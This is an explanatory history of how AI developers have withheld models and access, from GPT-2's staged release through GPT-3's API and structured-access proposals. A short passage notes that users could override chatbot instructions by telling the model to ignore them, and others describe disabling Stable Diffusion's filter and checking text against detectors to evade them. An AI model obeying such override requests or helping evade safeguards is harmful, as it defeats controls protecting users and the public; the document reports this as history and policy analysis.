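# How AI developers have withheld models, capabilities and knowledge: the precedents from GPT-2 to 2026

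## What can an AI developer withhold, and what did labs share before 2019?

Withholding is an AI developer's decision not to share a model, a capability, technical details or access. The companies that build the strongest AI systems now withhold something about nearly all of them. The practice became a public controversy in February 2019, when the research lab OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. Until then, AI researchers had shared much of their work freely, though less than the field's reputation for openness suggests.

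An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model does its task well. Whoever holds the weights can run, change and copy the model, and the developer has no practical way to get them back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model, if at all, only through the developer's service. Businesses usually do so through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can monitor, limit or cut off that traffic.

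A developer can withhold a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which customers could use only through an API. A developer can also withhold the whole model. Google did this with Imagen, an image generator, and its sister company DeepMind did it with Gopher, a language model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that only the developers could study either one. A third option is to offer the model but block one capability. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked mainly sexual images and let gore through. But anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, run the model on their own computer and switch the filter off, so blocking a capability works much better when the developer also withholds the weights.

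Developers can also withhold training details. EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, had to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API by testing them from outside. Some newer models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the trace from its o1 model. Finally, a developer can deny access to a particular party. In 2025, Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for OpenAI, a rival.

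Outsiders who cannot examine a model depend on what its developer writes about it. That document is now usually a system card, the developer's own report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards grew out of datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe models. Solaiman cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an early example of a model with a system card.

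### The gradient of release

Irene Solaiman wrote her paper at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In it, she placed the systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read the announcement, if there is one | Only what the developer chooses to show | Imagen, Gopher |
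| Gradual or staged | Use early or smaller versions while the rest waits | Harms that appear in those versions | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own site or chat bot | How the model answers, mostly by hand | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from a program; sometimes train the model further | How the model answers across large sets of test questions | GPT-3 |
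| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, and disable its filters | The model's inner workings, though not training data that the developer kept | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of the above, and try to rebuild the model | The data, code and documentation behind the model's behaviour | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Solaiman argues that towards the open end of the scale, audits and independent research get easier and misuse gets harder to control. The scale is only approximate, though, because staged release describes a timetable more than a kind of access, and GPT-2 has long been downloadable. Developers can also lose control of the timetable. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before it released the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman uses "gating" to mean choosing who gets access, and a developer can gate a hosted model, an API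 or a download. Gating a download is the weakest of these, because a researcher with permission can pass the files to a colleague without it.

Being allowed to download a large model is also little use to someone without the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which concerns whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. On that view, a free chat page may spread a capability further than weights that only a data centre can run.

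Solaiman's list of what developers can release may be the more useful part of her paper for judging a particular case. Besides the model itself, she distinguishes material for analysing risk (documentation, details of the training data, test results) from material for replication (a paper on the training process, code, settings). Developers may withhold the risk material because of intellectual property, consent or privacy, and the replication material because of competition, intellectual property or misuse. The same omission can therefore protect both the public and the company's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell from the omission alone which reason weighed more.

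*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) makes finer distinctions than Solaiman's scale. It splits a model into datasets, code and weights, each with parts that a developer can release separately, and it distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the interface, the standing instructions and any content filters. This helps with cases that fit Solaiman's scale badly. Hiding a reasoning trace or blocking a capability is a choice about the system, and a developer can make it without changing the model's position on the scale.

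The gradient remains a starting point for newer proposals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from it and from the related idea of structured access (controlled use through an interface), but objects that such schemes leave every decision with the developer. It proposes that regulating bodies administer the tiers instead.

### Publication before 2019

In its launch post of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. The large companies promised less but behaved similarly. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with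 the source code. He called this degree of openness "high but not maximal".

Bostrom explains why companies give their research away mainly through the economics of innovation, with altruism playing a small part. Able researchers want to publish because publications build their reputations, so a lab that forbids publishing has trouble hiring them. Doing original research keeps a firm's staff good enough to absorb other people's ideas. Copying takes time, so the originator has a head start even after publication, and the originator may own something else that the idea makes more valuable. If this account is right, the norm of openness depended on commercial conditions, and a company would have reason to drop it if secrecy became more valuable than easy recruitment.

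Among academics, openness was more of a moral norm. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, recall the backlash when *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched as a journal with paid access, and they note that leading conferences were starting to demand code and datasets. But they also observe that few researchers or labs always published a system that others could run, and that they often left out the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that these existing limits do not justify sharing even less.

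The fair baseline for later cases is therefore modest. Before 2019, labs usually published a paper that explained the method, sometimes released code, and seldom released everything.

### Early plans to share less

Several people close to the field expected even this much openness to shrink. Bostrom gave the most developed argument. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. He imagines a fully functional AI that needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. In a close race, a leading team that takes those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one. It faces the same risk if the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version.

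He also saw real benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group captures the gains from advanced AI, and it lets outsiders examine a project's safety. Bostrom thought outside scrutiny was especially valuable for safety, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do and much less about whether it is safe. He tentatively concluded that labs should share safety techniques as widely as they can, but that open science and code could become dangerous in the late stages of the race. His argument, which he calls preliminary, rests on assumptions about superintelligent AI. It offers little help in judging more ordinary risks, such as whether a text generator will help spammers.

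A project could also benefit from openness early on, when the drawbacks are small, and close later. Bostrom saw that this undercuts one of the main arguments for openness. If a lab can reverse its policy whenever it likes, its present openness is no credible assurance that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

OpenAI's founders were considering much the same switch in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence from a later court case and the company's own posts. In November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger. The sender's name is redacted in that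 collection, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He was considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow extremely fast. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

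OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of having effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The company therefore had good reason to choose an email that helped its case. The main text of its post also cuts Sutskever's sentence short, omitting a parenthesis in which he calls sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The full email supports OpenAI on one point, because it shows that the intention to withhold, and a safety reason for it, existed years before the company had a product to protect. It also shows that at least one founder saw the early openness partly as a way to hire people, much as Bostrom's economic analysis would predict.

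The idea soon spread beyond private letters. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that giving it away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. That August, Krakovna (2016) described in *Clopen AI* a year of discussion about which aspects of AI research should be open, with disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community.

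In 2018 OpenAI made the expectation official in its Charter, a statement of its principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, which is close to the distinction Bostrom had drawn. The Charter does not list competition as a reason for publishing less, or specify which findings OpenAI would withhold and who would decide. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement for the company, does not mention publishing research.

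### Lessons from computer security and flu research

Computer security and biology had already faced the problem of findings that could do harm. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells the maker first and publishes the details once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. In biology, the best-known dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. After months of argument, the board changed its position, and the journals published the papers with their methods in 2012.

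The comparison with AI only partly holds. A software flaw can be repaired by the software's maker, which ends the need for secrecy. A model that writes convincing propaganda has no equivalent repair, so a delay has to serve another purpose, such as allowing time to build tools that detect its output. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that a delay can help in this way, but they weigh that benefit against the chance that another group will soon build and release the same thing. They also point out that biology has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has centres that manage the disclosure of flaws. AI had no such bodies, and Solaiman still found no standards body for releases four years later. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

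## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what came of it?

In early 2019, OpenAI decided that its new text generator, GPT-2, might do harm. It had no outside body to consult, so it devised its own release procedure. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions, and looked for misuse but found no strong evidence of it. Other groups built comparable models before the nine months were over, and critics questioned from the start whether the delay served the public or OpenAI's reputation.

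### The announcement of February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from all the words before it, and by repeating this it can continue any passage a user supplies. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The design was much the same as GPT's, and the improvement came mostly from making the model and its training data bigger.

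OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, though not reliably. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or wrote about fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had picked the published samples by hand.

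OpenAI said it was not releasing the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It expected language models to make it cheaper to produce misleading news articles, impersonate people, post faked or abusive content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). It published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for producing text with it, but kept back the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI was withholding the finished model more than the knowledge of how to build it, because anyone who read the paper could learn its methods and, if they had the skill and could pay for the computing, make their own.

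OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its later posts about the model do not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though many people remember the company using it. The press attributed it to OpenAI, as in The Verge's headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). OpenAI was more tentative, calling its decision to withhold the model an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The headline is still a recognisable paraphrase, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse must think that releasing it would be too risky for the time being.

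OpenAI's second reason had less to do with GPT-2 itself. In its announcement, it quoted the passage of its Charter that predicted it would publish less, suggested that GPT-2 might be the beginning of this, and hoped that the case would help AI researchers discuss when to release models and code. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the announcement, had argued privately for less openness three years earlier. Three of his co-authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026.

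These two reasons should be judged differently. If the aim was to prevent harm, it matters whether GPT-2 was dangerous and whether the delay kept it from people who would have misused it. If the aim was to practise for more dangerous models, the delay could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI divided its approach into staged release and partnership-based sharing. It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2, studying the effects of each, and give chosen researchers early access to the two largest.

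| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience so far and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
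| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and a model card |

(OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.)

OpenAI wrote that the version it released in May carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many other groups could already train something as capable. It had also considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others were likely to publish similar models, and how much demand existed for good uses. So OpenAI was already judging a release partly by what it would add to the tools that people had or would soon have, which later writers call the marginal risk of a release.

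### What the tests found

By August, OpenAI had four research partners, who studied the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. A group at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on ways to measure its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors of machine-written text still worked on versions of the model trained further on a particular subject.

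The Cornell results bore most directly on whether to release GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had generated the GPT-2 samples and chosen which ones to show, to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work. The experiment therefore measured what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help more than the average quality of the model's writing.

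The Cornell team also compared different sizes of the model. OpenAI reported that readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The company treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But more than three quarters of the gain from the first score to the last came with the 774-million version, which had been public since August. When OpenAI announced the August release, it wrote that the research on persuasion made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", though it is hard to see how this caution affected the timetable.

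The scores also leave out much of what OpenAI had feared. In February it worried that a propagandist who no longer had to pay writers could produce far more text. A reader's opinion of a single article does not show how much cheaper a campaign becomes, or whether the full model needs less human editing than the smaller ones.

The Middlebury researchers found a more direct route to misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on small sets of texts representing four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each, which showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any had done so.

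#### Detecting the model's text

One argument for a delay was that it would give people time to build detectors. OpenAI built one by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough for a detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a usable one might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

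A hypothetical example shows why a detector must be so accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of both human and machine text correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

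OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that training detectors on this text made them more accurate and more robust. If good detectors need examples from the strongest model, withholding that model can slow the detection research that the delay is supposed to allow time for. OpenAI reduced this problem in May by publishing samples from all four versions of GPT-2, about 250,000 for each version and setting. But outsiders without the full model could not fine-tune it, as a propagandist might, to test whether their detectors still worked. Publishing the detector also created a risk, because a propagandist can check text against it and use only what it fails to flag.

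#### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also monitored online forums for misuse of the versions already in circulation. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes some people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in the forums OpenAI could read. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had given them the idea. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

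This is weaker evidence than it may sound. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, and how people used those could not show what they would do with the full model. Careful users, especially governments, would not discuss their plans on a public forum, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The finding also does not show whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, the delay worked, or misuse went unnoticed.

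### Replications and rival models

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2. It wrote in February that some researchers had the technical ability to do it. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Connor Leahy, a student using computing power provided by Google, was one of the first people to announce a replication of GPT-2, but he decided not to publish his model. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), a paper from researchers at the software company Salesforce, reports that he cited similar concerns about misuse and wanted to help set a social norm for later releases. The paper says he "purportedly" reproduced GPT-2, since nobody else could check. Keeping a replication private slows the spread of a model, but it also leaves outsiders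 unsure how easy the model is to copy, which they need to know to judge the original decision to withhold it.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized model in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, interviewed Gokaslan for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). He objected to the length of OpenAI's delay and pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

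OpenAI had invited that comparison by calling its plan "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that ideas from that field are especially useful for arguing for prompt and full publication, and that the teams who published language models after GPT-2 relied on them heavily. OpenAI had no repair to wait for and so no reason to adopt the one-month limit, but it needed another way to decide how long to wait. It never said what conditions had to be met before it would release the full model. In August it planned to release it "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

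Other developers of similar models also limited what they released. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, which writes fake news articles and can also detect them. According to OpenAI's report, Grover's developers argued that such generators should be released because a strong generator is also a strong defence against the text it produces. They still held back their largest versions at first. OpenAI counted them and the company Hugging Face as having adopted a staged release like its own. Hugging Face had built a conversational model on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a medium-sized version of its text generator.

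Some developers followed OpenAI's example, though not for long. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, and Salesforce published CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2, in September. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, but wrote that it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay could no longer keep anyone from obtaining a model of that size, so the main reason left for continuing it in its last weeks was to complete the experiment.

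### The criticisms

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Howard reported complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and did not deserve the press coverage, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract more of it. Packt Hub, a trade site, collected some of the reactions on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", spreading fear and obstructing the reproduction of results. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good but that the secrecy benefited OpenAI in any case, because it made the model look more impressive, prevented others from checking, and let the company talk about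 saving the world.

Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI attention. When VentureBeat recalled the charge of a publicity stunt that August, it noted that the company had since changed its non-profit status and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, but neither event shows why OpenAI withheld the model in February. The company's founders had been discussing such decisions in private since 2015, which suggests that the concern was real, though a sincere decision can also be good publicity. By OpenAI's own account, the publicity prompted some of the talk of misuse on the forums. A quiet release of the small model might have avoided that, but it would not have started the public discussion that OpenAI wanted.

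Critics said that others could copy GPT-2, and the Brown students showed they were right. OpenAI had conceded this in advance, and a few months' delay still has value if people use the time. But such a delay does the most harm to those with the least money. A government or a large company could have trained its own GPT-2 in 2019, while a university group studying bias or propaganda often could not. VentureBeat lists the harm to such researchers among the early objections.

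OpenAI responded by sharing the unreleased versions with its partners and publishing sample outputs for everyone else. This helped, but OpenAI chose the partners and set the terms. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted in a paper covering the case that staged release makes independent evaluation harder, according to the summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020). This may be the most lasting criticism, since OpenAI asked the public to accept that the full model was riskier than the small one when few people outside the company could test that claim.

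The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special is in some tension with the complaint that OpenAI seriously hindered research by withholding it. The two can be partly reconciled, because a model may contain no new ideas and still cost more to rebuild than a university can afford.

The Salesforce researchers thought OpenAI had restrained itself too little. In *Pretrained AI Models* they called its self-regulation "rather limited" because it restricted distribution of the trained model but did not stop the research. They argued that voluntary moratoriums had failed in other sciences and that a half-measure might encourage the race for better models. Salesforce had its own interest, since it had released a competing model, and its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had earlier criticised OpenAI for delaying release at all. Still, OpenAI agreed with much of the argument. It had written in its announcement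 that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI that no one could control research on them without slowing the whole field.

OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, answered the common objection that society had coped with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It also argued that AI research could only continue sustainably if researchers considered how others might misuse the models they release. This second argument supports OpenAI's wish to set a precedent, regardless of how dangerous GPT-2 itself was.

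### What machine-learning researchers thought

The people who posted about GPT-2 in February 2019 may not have been typical of the field. Later that year, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed a broader group for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back its full model.

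One question was whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. A majority agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. But the question covered only whether to hold the discussion, not what to do if it raised serious concerns, so a researcher could support review and still think that OpenAI should have published GPT-2 immediately.

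Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each rated three of seven items, chosen at random, on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the top step, compared with only 22% for the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share code and training data, but insisted on this less than on describing the methods. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

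OpenAI had published the kinds of material that most of these researchers thought must be shared, and withheld those that relatively few thought must be. It is therefore hard to claim that the company broke a settled rule of the field, though it did go against what many of them encouraged. The respondents also trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than most other technology companies on the list. These results need some caution because the response rate was low, and people interested in governance may have been more willing to answer. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents, but they could compare only traits such as workplace and citation record, not opinions.

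### The search for shared rules

OpenAI also tried to widen the discussion beyond GPT-2. In March 2019 it held a dinner on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. By the summer the two were working on questions that scientists might ask themselves before publishing, and on frameworks for making publication decisions. This work became the Partnership's project on responsible publication norms for machine learning.

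In May 2020 the Partnership and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, held two workshops on the subject, and the institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) drew on them. Its most concrete proposal was to score papers for risk during peer review. Reviewers would pick the relevant risks from a list, with each risk weighted by how bad its consequences could be. They would rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 5, multiply the rating by the weight and add up the results. If the average across reviewers passed a set threshold, the publisher could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions. The report does not propose any weights or a threshold, which would be hard to set. Reviewers would also need to estimate how likely people were to misuse something like GPT-2, and OpenAI had no firm answer to that after nine months of study.

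The institute also listed ways stricter norms could go wrong. They might push risky research underground, away from criticism, though the institute thought this unlikely because researchers at universities and companies need respected publications for their careers. It took more seriously the risk that people who profit from a model would use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole, suppressing research that reveals a problem with the model and claiming to do so out of caution. The institute warned that people could also exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers to keep it from being published. As a safeguard, it proposed that publishers keep a public list of the papers they reject, with reasons.

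Zhang and colleagues report that in 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work, and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them. But a conference can review only what is submitted to it, and a company that withholds a model doesn't have to submit it. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on its own website, so a public list of rejected papers would not have included it. Neither the Partnership nor the institute had any power to make a company explain what it withheld.

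## How did paid access replace published models between 2020 and 2023?

For each version of GPT-2, OpenAI could only choose between publishing the weights and keeping them. With its next model, GPT-3, the company kept the weights on its own servers and sold access to the model. Within three years, this had become the usual way to offer a leading AI model. Some stricter developers showed their systems in papers and demonstrations but did not let the public use them. Rivals often made similar systems available, sometimes within months.

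### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish any of the weights, but on 11 June it announced an API and invited people to apply for a private trial. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with the company's caution over GPT-2.

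OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights, so an API would help smaller businesses more than releasing the weights would. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting or withdrawing access.

The third reason concerned the main weakness of the GPT-2 release, which was that OpenAI had to search public forums for signs of misuse. With paid access, it could monitor use directly. OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before the public could use it, asking how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. It worried most about applications that let people produce large amounts of any text they liked. A customer could make such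 an application safer by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length or subject.

These controls also served a commercial purpose. A company that sells access has to know its customers, count their requests and keep the weights away from anyone who might offer the same model more cheaply. It needs much the same things to police misuse, so the choice of an API does not show whether safety or income mattered more to OpenAI.

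Decisions where safety and revenue conflicted are more informative about OpenAI's motives. The company kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, 17 months after the launch, so people who might have paid had to wait. OpenAI (2021) said it could end the list because of better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. This is some evidence that safety affected the timetable, though a shortage of computing power could also explain the waiting list.

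The licence that Microsoft obtained in September 2020 is harder to explain on safety grounds. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its announcement, and assured API customers that nothing would change for them. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company unique access to the code behind GPT-3, so that it could build the model into its products. Everyone else could only send requests. Sharing the model with one large company, also a major investor in OpenAI, did not reduce the risk of misuse, though it may not have added much.

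Elon Musk had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, but he called Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 "the opposite of open", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also spoke to GeekWire. He said that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with the big companies' labs, and that he didn't begrudge it that.

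Outsiders took much longer to build a substitute for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. Two students had published a copy of GPT-2 after six months, but the first downloadable models of GPT-3's size, Meta's OPT-175B and the international project BLOOM, came out in May and July 2022, about two years after OpenAI's paper. Since the paper explained the method, cost was probably a greater obstacle than secrecy. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it again sold access, but this time it also withheld the model's size and training method.

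### The theory of structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that an API can let people use a model without giving them the information they would need to alter or rebuild it. Selective publication cannot do this, because a model's weights are both a tool people can use and information they can copy, and a developer who publishes the weights hands over both.

Shevlane argues that withholding only some of the information works badly for a technology with both good and harmful uses, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. In 2019 Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the code that makes it produce text, because its answers were often offensive. But anyone determined enough could find substitute code online. He sees a similar problem in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because a smaller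 model is worse at everything, including harmless uses.

His alternative needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use a model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from getting round them by retraining the model or building their own copy. Turning away customers who want medical diagnoses, for example, is simpler than trying to prevent a model from giving them by removing medical texts from its training data. A developer that provides access through an interface can also change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

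Some of these controls were weaker than they looked. Shevlane describes how a company could use GPT-3 to build a chatbot that discusses only mathematics, by preceding each question with a few examples of the chatbot declining to discuss anything else. He says only that one would hope the model follows the pattern. In September 2022, users of similar applications found that they could often override such instructions by asking the model to ignore them.

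The developer can also relax its own rules. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was keen in 2021 to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3. In November 2022 it released its own free open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI had better safeguards by then, but no outside body had to approve them.

Outside researchers who can use a model only through an interface cannot examine its inner workings. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment, since OpenAI said it was constantly upgrading the technology behind its API. OpenAI set up a programme for academics, which drew tens of thousands of applicants, though places were at first very limited. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, and so influenced which questions outsiders could study as well as who could study them.

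Shevlane thought better interfaces could recover some of what researchers had lost. A researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He did not settle how much researchers could learn about a model without learning how to copy it.

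He also proposed institutions to go with the technology. One was "GitHub for structured access", a central service named after the site where programmers share code. It would host models from many developers, and a body with expert staff would decide who could use which capabilities. This would help universities and small companies that cannot afford to run their own service. Governments or civil society bodies could set standards for access, and governments could require developers to give some outside researchers access.

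These proposals were partly an answer to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI companies. Shevlane replies that open release does not distribute power as widely as people assume, because users can use a model freely but have no say in how others use it. Open release may also most benefit those who already have power. For example, employers can use monitoring software on their workers, who can hardly use it on their employers. This is a good argument against treating open release as democratic in itself, but it does not show that a company's private control is any more democratic. Shevlane accepts that the company keeps its power unless someone builds the wider system of governance. OpenAI and its competitors adopted the interface without waiting for that system.

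### Google's unreleased chatbot and image generators

Google had a strong chatbot years before ChatGPT but kept it mostly inside the company. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which reprints a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, relies largely on former employees and unnamed sources for its account. Engineer Daniel De Freitas started the chatbot, then called Meena, as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 paper. His team wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's. A former product manager said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

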